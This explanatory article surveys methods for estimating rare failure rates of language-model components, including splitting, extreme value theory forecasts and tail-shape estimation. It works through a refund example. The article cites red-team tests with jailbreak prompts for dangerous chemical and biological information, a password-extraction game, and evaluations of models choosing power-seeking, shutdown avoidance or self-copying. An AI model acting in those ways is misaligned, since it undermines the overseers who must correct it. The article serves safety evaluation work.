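Splitting needs a graded score, like those Dorman and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use. If the refund component either follows the policy exactly or pays $9,000, nearly every request has an overpayment of zero, so the tester can't pick out a worst tenth to keep and has to return to naive sampling. The 20-letter code in the earlier example causes the same problem.

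If the component approves a refund by choosing a particular token, the probability of that token may be a more useful score. It can rise from one in a billion to one in 1,000 while the component still refuses every request.

Even with a graded score, the search can concentrate on the wrong kind of failure. Suppose delivery charges, which never exceed $50, cause many small overpayments. Overpayments above $500 happen only on foreign-currency orders, which make up one request in 10,000 and always fail. The first 1,000 requests have a 90% chance of including no such order. The search would then concentrate on delivery charges and eventually give an estimate of zero, unless a small change could turn a domestic order into a foreign one. If the first set did include one foreign order, the estimate would be about one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Almost every search would therefore be badly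 wrong, even though the average over many searches would be about right.

Engineers have the same problem when a structure can fail in several ways. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) write in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the search can get trapped in one region and give an inaccurate estimate. To prevent this, they choose the intermediate thresholds so that survivors remain in several directions.

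For many failures, nobody knows how to write a suitable score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds one from labelled examples instead. It represents each case by a neural network's activations and scores the case by how close these are to the activations for known failures. On misclassified handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with conventional subset simulation.

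They also applied the method to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. Because a high score does not always mean a real failure, they apply a correction:

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score highly. If one case in 10,000 has a high score, precision is 60% and recall is 80%, the failure probability is 0.000075.

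The corrected estimates differed from reference probabilities by 2.6% on average. But the references were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the true error could be much larger. The correction also requires labelled failures from the population of interest, which testers of very rare failures usually don't have.

### Splitting partly written outputs

The methods described so far search through inputs. Liu and colleagues instead fix one input and estimate p(x) for it, using a form of splitting called weighted ensemble. They pause the model at several points while it writes and generate more continuations from the partial outputs that seem closer to failure.

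Suppose the model begins 100 replies to a refund request, each with a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, 96 are heading towards a refusal and four towards an approval. The tester randomly keeps 50 replies from the first group and copies those in the second until there are also 50. The total weight of each group stays the same, so each reply in the first group now has a weight of 0.0192 and each reply in the second has a weight of 0.0008. If five replies in the second group end in an improper refund and none in the first do, the estimated probability of an improper refund is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

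The original model writes all the text, so the tester doesn't need an altered model, unlike in Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. The tester can also reuse the same outputs with a different definition of failure. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the partial outputs, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. An unbiased estimate can still be zero most of the time, as in the foreign-currency example. The researchers group the outputs by either a score for the text so far or the model's internal activations, which only someone with access to the model's weights can see.

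### Splitting in a model's activations

Searching through inputs is difficult with text because replacing a single token can change the output completely. Parulekar and Liu avoid this by changing a model's activations instead of its text. Their method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), works as follows:

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and record the activations in its final layer.
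2. Rescale the activations and describe each one with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.
3. Score each set of activations by subtracting the highest score of any other token from the target token's score. The model chooses the target once this difference reaches zero.
4. Apply splitting to 2,000 sets of activations, with 900 small changes per copy at each level. The changes tend to move towards typical activations, and the method rejects any that fall below the threshold.

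The search reruns only the last part of the network after each change. But there may be no input that produces the activations it finds, and the estimate depends on the distribution chosen in the second step.

The researchers tested the method on Wu and Hilton's three small models. They also proposed a new measure of error, because Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss is

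loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to q

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The number α controls how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. If ε is negligible, an estimate ten times too low has the same loss as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, about five times the loss when α is 2, and 100 times the loss when α is 3. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives Wu and Hilton's loss. The researchers suggest setting α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. At every setting, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

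The table shows average losses over the eight input distributions for two values of α.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
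| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS had the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates carried equal penalties, although quadratic logit decomposition was almost as good on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried the larger penalty, quadratic logit decomposition's tendency to overestimate helped it. Importance sampling's zero estimates greatly increased its loss in both comparisons.

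Even the best of these results is poor. When α is 1.5, the loss would be 17 if every estimate were about 110 times too high, although a few very bad estimates could also produce that average. GA-AMLS's advantage was mainly on the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two larger models for tokens with probabilities above about one in two million.

Repeating a GA-AMLS search would not reveal most of the error. Five searches for the same token usually gave similar estimates, but the size of the error varied greatly between tokens. The worst underestimates seem to come from the assumed distribution of activations. For 12 tokens on random hexadecimal text, the researchers varied how heavy the distribution's tails were. At least 1,000-fold underestimates occurred for 11 tokens with a normal distribution, one with the standard setting, and none with the heaviest tails. A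 tester who didn't know the true probabilities would have trouble telling which setting was right.

GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition. The researchers describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence that can't certify a model as safe.

### Runaway responses to synthetic prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make gradual changes to text. The method, RARETRAP, needs only a model's responses, so it also works on hosted services.

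The method starts with 200 random numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, where each token has a position. The method replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. A small change to the random numbers usually moves the points only slightly, so many of the tokens can stay the same. The prompts are mostly meaningless strings of characters from several scripts.

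The researchers studied two failures. One was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The other was extreme repetition, which they measured with

repetition = 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

Here Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A response counted as a failure if its score was at least 0.99. For example, a response would score 0.992, and so count as a failure, if only 20% of its sequences of each length (two, three and four tokens) were distinct.

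They tested ten open models with greedy decoding, starting with 200 prompts. If at least 20 failed, they reported the share that failed and stopped, as happened in 16 of the 40 combinations of model, surrogate and type of failure. The paper's headline figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" therefore refers to naive sampling of common failures. If fewer than 20 failed, they increased the first set to 1,000 prompts and began splitting. These searches took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs and gave probabilities as low as 0.04%.

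The table shows the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens for eight of the models, with two kinds of prompts.

| Model | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings | Prompts from the model's own embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
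| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

**These probabilities are not "estimates of deployment prevalence"**, as Eshra and colleagues warn. The figure for Phi-4-reasoning means that it exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 strings in each test, which is weak evidence of how often it would do so with real customers. Changing the surrogate changes the input distribution, which changed the probability for Nemotron-Nano-9B by a factor of about 60. The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same synthetic prompts, or for finding examples of a failure that developers can study.

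The researchers also tested two commercial models from early 2026 for excessively long outputs, using the Qwen3-0.6B prompts. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" setting. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user would have received no answer. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Both models used their default sampling settings, so these probabilities reflect random variation in the outputs as well as in the prompts.

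Response length worked as a graded score only up to a point. In one search on Nemotron-Nano-9B, the threshold rose from 637 to 1,267 tokens and then jumped to the 20,000-token limit. Once a response failed to stop, it tended to continue to whatever limit the researchers had set.

For four combinations, the researchers ran RARETRAP five times and compared the results with naive sampling. In all four cases, the average estimate was within the 95% confidence interval from naive sampling. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

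Single searches can be less accurate. For Qwen3-14B, the estimated probability was 0.39% for responses of at least 20,000 tokens but 0.76% for responses of at least 32,768. Any response that reaches the higher length also reaches the lower one, so at least one estimate must be wrong unless the two searches used different versions of the prompt formula.

Tied scores can also bias the estimate. RARETRAP multiplies it by 0.1 at each intermediate threshold, even if more than a tenth of the responses reach that threshold. If 30% reached it because many had the same length, that step would make the estimate three times too low. In one search with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two steps in a row. The paper gives no probability for that search.

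## Extrapolating to unseen extremes with extreme value theory

Unlike splitting, which requires new runs at each threshold until some of them fail, extreme value theory needs only the results of an ordinary test. A tester examines how quickly the highest scores rise as they become rarer, then extends that pattern to scores that would appear only in a much larger sample.

### Maxima and values above a threshold

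The theory has two basic results. One concerns maxima, such as the largest overpayment in each batch of n refund requests. Averages of many independent values usually follow a normal distribution approximately, whatever distribution the values come from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar rule for maxima. If the maximum of n independent values, after suitable shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, then the probability that it is at most z has the form

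exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter, ξ, can be positive, zero or negative, which gives three possible limits:

- If ξ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution. The original values have a heavy tail, so extreme values are fairly common and have no upper limit.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution. Normal, lognormal and exponential values all lead to this limit.
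- If ξ is negative, the limit is a reversed Weibull distribution, and the values have an upper limit.

The other result concerns all the values above a high threshold, u. For the same three types of distribution, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ).

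Suppose the retailer studies overpayments above $500 and σ is $200. The table shows how much the shape matters.

| Shape ξ | Exceeded by 1 in 10 of these overpayments | By 1 in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | $850 | $1,047 | $1,158 | $1,300 |
| 0 | $961 | $1,421 | $1,882 | None |
| 0.5 | $1,365 | $4,100 | $12,749 | None |

When ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in rarity adds the same amount, about $461. When ξ is positive, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before, and when ξ is negative, each adds less.

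To estimate a very small probability with the peaks-over-threshold method, the tester fits σ and ξ to the values above u. The formula then gives the probability that a value above u also exceeds some higher level, and the tester multiplies this by the share of all values that exceed u. If one request in 1,000 leads to an overpayment above $500, σ is $200 and ξ is zero, then about one in a million leads to an overpayment above $1,882. The tester has to choose u carefully, because a very high threshold leaves few values to fit, while a low one includes ordinary values for which the formula may be wrong.

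### A forecast from the ten highest failure probabilities

As the score to extrapolate, Jones and colleagues use the per-input failure probability, p(x). It can vary from one in a billion to one in 100 across inputs, even if a single run on each input produces no failure. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m inputs from the input distribution and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
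3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of all inputs, S, that would reach each one. The i-th highest gets a share of i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that one input in n should reach: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The tester then converts this score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

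The double logarithm maps the range from 0 to 1 onto all real numbers, so the forecast is always a valid probability. The straight line follows from extreme value theory if the maxima of the scores tend towards a Gumbel distribution, because the tail of the scores is then approximately exponential, and the logarithm of an exponential tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues therefore assume that ξ is zero for these scores rather than estimating it. They motivate this choice by analogy with how regularly a language model's loss falls during training, but the main support is how well the forecasts worked.

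On this line, −log p is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of refund requests have a p(x) of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.001. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The next two values are 5.18 and 3.89, which means one request in 10,000 is forecast to have a p(x) of at least 0.0056, and one in 100,000 at least 0.021. Multiplying p(x) by ten at each step would instead give forecasts of 0.01 and 0.1, and then a probability of 1 for one request in a million.

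The same line can be used to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among n inputs, which is roughly the value that one input in n reaches. For 100,000 requests, the forecast is 0.021.

The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The tester forecasts it by reading the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share of inputs. For a threshold of 0.01, the forecast in this example is about one request in 26,000.

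Jones and colleagues use simulation to calculate the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n inputs is run once. They draw n inputs at random, taking p(x) from the test results for ordinary inputs and from the line for inputs rarer than any in the test. In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 requests is about 42%, even if the safest 99% of requests never fail.

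### Tests of the forecasts

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to obtain the information. The researchers divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. They studied two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

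In most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability that the model would reply with one particular sentence containing the information. The researchers could calculate even extremely small values in a single pass, without sampling.

They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a normal distribution. Ordinary prompts largely determine that fit, while the straight line uses only the ten most dangerous. The table gives the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm, converted to a factor.

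| Quantity | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

Straight-line forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. A method with no bias would be too low half of the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error here.

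The errors were very uneven. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was a factor of 47, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors mattered little in practice, because the probability of any exact sentence tends to be tiny. The average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten.

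A model can reveal dangerous information in many wordings, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of risk. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. They kept only substances for which no prompt in a first sample of 100 had elicited a key term more than half the time. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. The method correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the deployment.

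If the retailer estimates p(x) by repeated sampling, an input with no observed failure has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At least ten inputs must therefore fail at least once. If most requests have a p(x) of one in a million, 100 runs of each will not be enough.

Choosing the highest estimates also favours inputs that failed often by chance. Suppose 1,000 requests all have a p(x) of exactly 1%, and the retailer runs each one 100 times. About 18 will fail four or more times, so the ten highest estimates will almost certainly all be 4% or more. The fitted line would then show a rising risk that doesn't exist. Running the ten selected requests again, and counting only the new runs, would reveal the mistake.

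Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by dropping inputs unlikely to be among the ten highest, or by using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues propose their own importance-sampling estimates for this purpose.

The method also worked in a test where no one was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set up a model as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer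 most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

A developer can use the forecasts to decide how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the highest p(x) reached by the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be slightly too high in this experiment, and more so for longer extrapolations.

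The researchers needed to measure the true values, so none of the deployments was more than about 1,000 times as large as the test. They argue correctly that larger deployments would extend the line only slightly on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight at a billion inputs. The test and deployment inputs also came from the same distribution, and the method provides no measure of uncertainty.

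### A forecast for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues made a different kind of forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. They took the paraphrases described earlier, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a p(x) of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new requests will exceed τ is

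1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the test requests have a p(x) above 0.1, a batch of 100 new requests has a 63% chance of containing at least one such request. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

This method doesn't extrapolate beyond the test, although the researchers present it as an application of extreme value theory. If no test request exceeds τ, the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size. With about 2,300 test requests, the true share above τ could still be as high as 0.13% by the rule of three. At that rate, a deployment of 5,400 requests would almost certainly contain at least one above τ.

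The deployment requests were also similar to the test requests. The researchers split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the deployment set had several other wordings in the test set. The experiment shows that a sample of wordings can represent other wordings of the same questions, which is useful given how much p(x) varies between them. It provides little evidence about questions on new subjects.

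### Why forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a straight-line forecast assumes the tail stays straight as far as the deployment extends, and that the test includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores. They analysed mathematically how the forecast error arises and found that some error remains even when both assumptions hold.

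This remaining error is rank noise. The method treats the highest score among 1,000 test inputs as one that about one input in 1,000 would reach, but the true share depends on which inputs happened to be drawn. There is a 28% chance that fewer than one input in 3,000 would reach it, and only a 5% chance that more than three in 1,000 would. On average, the highest scores are therefore rarer than the method assumes, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. A different formula for the shares in step 3 can remove the average bias, but not the random variation.

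Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces noise, but may include scores from a part of the distribution where the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than the line does, and too low if they rise faster.

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these effects in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They calculated five scores, including reply length and classifier-rated toxicity. With 5,000 test conversations and 50,000 in the simulated deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. For three of these four, this is probably because the scores approach a ceiling that the line does not account for.

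The most dangerous error occurs when the test is missing a rare kind of input. A test of a few hundred refund requests would probably contain none of the forged notes described earlier, which succeed 20% of the time. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary requests, and the line would describe only how p(x) varies among those. It might forecast a worst-query risk of a few in a million when the true value is 0.2.

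A better statistical method would not solve this problem, because no method can forecast a model's behaviour on forged notes from its behaviour on ordinary requests if the two are unrelated.

A small difference between the test and real use can have the same effect. Suppose the two populations are identical, except that two in every million real requests are of a kind absent from the test. Most measures of the difference between the populations would be close to zero. But a deployment of a million requests has an 86% chance of containing at least one request of the new kind, and p(x) for such a request could be anything. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for two common measures, no amount of overall similarity limits the tail error at every deployment size.

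Another experiment tested forecasts on 85,601 WildChat prompts labeled toxic in the dataset. The score was based on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The experiment covered eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each combination of test size and deployment size, the forecast was repeated 200 times with different random prompts.

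**The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.** With 44 test prompts, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast in the median repetition. The error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. These ratios exaggerate the typical error because they come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst. The test set was also smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used.

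The inputs may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues' prompts for each substance all came from one set of instructions to one model, so they were probably similar. The toxic prompts came from real users, who write many different kinds of prompt, some of them rare. The retailer's requests also come from real users, so the toxic prompts are probably the better guide to how well a forecast would work for the refund component.

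### Training a model so that forecasts work

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

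Training a model to reduce forecast error could make it more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training could correct it by raising the risk on the test inputs. In one experiment with no safeguard, the squared error on new tasks fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore excludes any adjustment that reduces the error by raising an input's risk score.

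The researchers tried the method on a game in which a model's instructions contain a secret password and users try to make the model reveal it. About 0.3% of the users' prompts were much more effective than the rest, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

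The squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. Correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula fitted to the training passwords reduced it by a factor of less than six. So did ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the probability of revealing the password. Both kinds of training reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the forecast matters less because the failure has practically disappeared.

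In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent to perform the task well. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts with a fitted formula, the error fell by a factor of 52 with the new method and 26 with training on the task.

The first attempts on real toxic prompts failed. Forecasts improved in all 12 training runs, but the models had stopped working. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave ordinary prompts to some of the models, most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A model that always begins its reply with an asterisk is easy to forecast, so they do not count these results as evidence for the method.

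They then developed a gentler version that keeps the risk scores close to their original values. For the toxic prompts, it improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so a typical forecast error fell by a little less than half. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. In a harder version of the password game, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4.

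Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. The researchers checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger, four-billion-parameter model. The original version revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, while the trained version never revealed it.

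The researchers have tested the method only on models with up to eight billion parameters. Training requires scores for sets of inputs as large as the deployments it simulates. A developer who can obtain those scores doesn't need a forecast for those inputs, so the method is most useful when the developer will later need many forecasts from small tests of similar tasks. The researchers have not tested it against a change in the inputs that the developer failed to anticipate, such as the first appearance of forged notes.

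### Estimating the shape of the tail

A tester who doesn't want to assume that ξ is zero can estimate it from the data. In principle, two components with the same average score and the same conditional value at risk (CVaR) could have tails of different shapes, and the one with the larger ξ would have worse extremes. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) looked for such differences between four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model completed 30,000 text openings from a dataset that tends to provoke toxic language, and a classifier gave every completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

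In an earlier trial with 2,000 openings, Zhou had compared a model with a copy whose inputs contained random noise. The estimates of ξ, from the top 5% of scores, were 0.69 and 0.97. A real difference of 0.28 would be important. In the refund example, changing ξ from 0 to 0.28 would raise the overpayment that one in 1,000 exceeds from $1,882 to about $4,700. With 30,000 openings, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

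The top 5% of 2,000 scores is only 100 values. For large samples, the standard error of an estimate of ξ from N values above the threshold is approximately

(1 + ξ)/√N

With 100 values for each model and a ξ of about 0.8, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.25, so a difference of 0.28 is unsurprising even if the tails are identical. A goodness-of-fit test for the generalized Pareto distribution did not reveal this uncertainty, because a distribution can fit the data well even when its shape parameter is very uncertain.

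Zhou calculates that, when ξ is near zero, at least 1,570 values above the threshold are needed from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ. If the threshold is set at the top 5%, each model needs about 31,400 openings. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about 125,600 per model.

Bounded scores caused a different error. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the four estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails with no upper limit, even though the score cannot exceed 1. The classifier gives many very different toxic texts almost the same score, just below 1. Here the test of fit did reject the distribution for three of the four models.

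Zhou then converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. The distribution fitted the top 1% of converted scores for all four models, and the estimates of ξ were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were no longer heavy. Jones and colleagues' double logarithm also removes the limits at 0 and 1, but neither conversion can recover differences that a classifier's scores don't reflect.

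A tester who tries only one threshold can also report a false difference between models. Zhou compared every pair of models at five thresholds. At the top 3% of scores, two models seemed to differ in shape by 0.139, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. No pair differed in this way at the other four thresholds. Each model's estimate rose and fell by more than 0.139 as the threshold changed, so Zhou rejected the result.

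Zhou found no convincing difference in shape between models with similar averages and similar CVaR. However, only one pair was similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the minimum of 0.1 that Zhou had set in advance, so the study doesn't rule out that shape sometimes matters. It also shows how easily a tester can find a difference that isn't there. The retailer could avoid the same mistakes by checking several thresholds and planning the sample size before the test.

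### When counting needs fewer samples

Even when the theory is correct, estimating its parameters can take more data than counting failures directly. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how many samples each approach needs to estimate a probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence. Direct counting needs roughly 480/p samples, or 480 million when p is one in a million.

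Knowing the family of the distribution greatly reduces the number of samples needed. If the values are known to be normal, exponential or Pareto, the number grows with the square of log(1/p) instead of with 1/p. But choosing the wrong family can make the estimate very inaccurate. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a normal distribution puts the probability of a value above 16.3 at about four in a million. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

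Extreme value theory should avoid this choice, since the generalized Pareto distribution applies to the tails of many families. Ahn and colleagues first tested it on values generated from a generalized Pareto distribution with a ξ of 0.5, so the formula was exactly right and only its parameters were unknown. For probabilities of about one in a million or higher, fitting the distribution still took more samples than naive sampling. They then tried another heavy-tailed distribution, for which the formula is only approximate. Even with over a billion samples, none of the thresholds they tried gave an estimate within 10% of the true value for a probability of about one in a million.

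These results apply to heavy tails and to particular ways of estimating the parameters. Jones and colleagues' method fixes ξ at zero, which leaves one fewer parameter to estimate. An error of a factor of two or three may also be acceptable in a safety test.

The comparison also assumes the tester can collect as many samples as either method needs. A retailer that can run its component on several hundred million requests should count the failures. With only 1,000 requests and no failures, counting gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the average failure rate. Extrapolation can give a much lower figure, but that figure is reliable only if the tail stays straight and the 1,000 requests include every important kind.

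## From a component's failure rate to the risk of a decision

To estimate its losses from a failure rate, the retailer also needs to know how many decisions the component will make, how much each failure costs and how many failures someone will catch before the money is paid out.

### The yearly loss

The expected yearly loss is

decisions × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average cost of an uncaught failure

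Suppose the component handles 2 million refund requests a year. It failed three times in a test of 300,000 runs, so the estimated failure rate is one in 100,000. Staff catch half of the failures before payment, and the others cost $5,000 on average. The expected loss is 2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50,000 a year.

Three failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about one in 485,000 to one in 34,000, so the expected loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to $146,000.

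The actual loss will also vary by chance. With ten uncaught failures expected in a year, the standard deviation from chance alone is √10, or about 3.2 failures. The 58% relative error in the estimated rate corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.8 failures. The combined standard deviation is √(3.2² + 5.8²), or 6.6 failures, which is about $33,000. Most of this comes from uncertainty about the rate, and a test ten times as long would reduce that part from 5.8 failures to about 1.8.

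The other numbers are uncertain too. If the retailer planted ten overpayments and its staff caught five, the 95% interval for the share they catch would be 19% to 81%. The average cost of a failure may be even less certain. If one failure in 100 cost $300,000 and the rest cost about $2,000, the average would still be $5,000, but the retailer would lose about $20,000 in nine years out of ten and over $300,000 in the other.

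Multiplying all the worst values would exaggerate the risk, because they are unlikely to occur together. A simulation avoids this. In each round, the retailer draws a failure rate and a catch rate from distributions that reflect its test results, then draws a number of failures and a cost for each one. Thousands of rounds give a distribution of yearly losses that reflects the uncertainty in all four quantities.

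The formula can also be used to find the highest failure rate that keeps the expected loss acceptable, much as Dong and colleagues use fault trees to set targets for a component. If the retailer can accept an expected loss of $20,000 a year, the failure rate must be at most one in 250,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 750,000 runs without a failure.

Sending decisions to staff when the component reports low confidence can catch more failures. *ELICITED* (2026) examined whether confidence warns of errors in emergency triage, where patients receive a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The worst errors assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made such errors, but other models could make them without a drop in confidence. A retailer therefore has to measure how many serious failures this method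 catches, not how many errors it catches in general.

### Voting over three runs

The retailer could run the component three times on each request and take the majority decision. If the runs are independent, the vote fails when at least two of them fail:

P(majority fails) = 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³

| p(x) for one run | Majority of three |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
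| 90% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

If p(x), the probability of failure on input x, is 1% on every input, a majority vote over three runs reduces the failure rate from 1% to about 0.03%. If the component always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, voting leaves the rate at 1%. On inputs where p(x) is above 50% but below 100%, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single run.

In the example with forged notes, which make up 0.1% of requests and succeed 20% of the time, majority voting would reduce the average failure rate only from about one in 5,000 to one in 9,600. If all three runs had to approve a refund, a forged note would succeed 0.8% of the time, and the average failure rate would fall to about one in 125,000. But if each run wrongly refuses 2% of genuine requests, requiring unanimous approval would wrongly refuse 5.9% of them.

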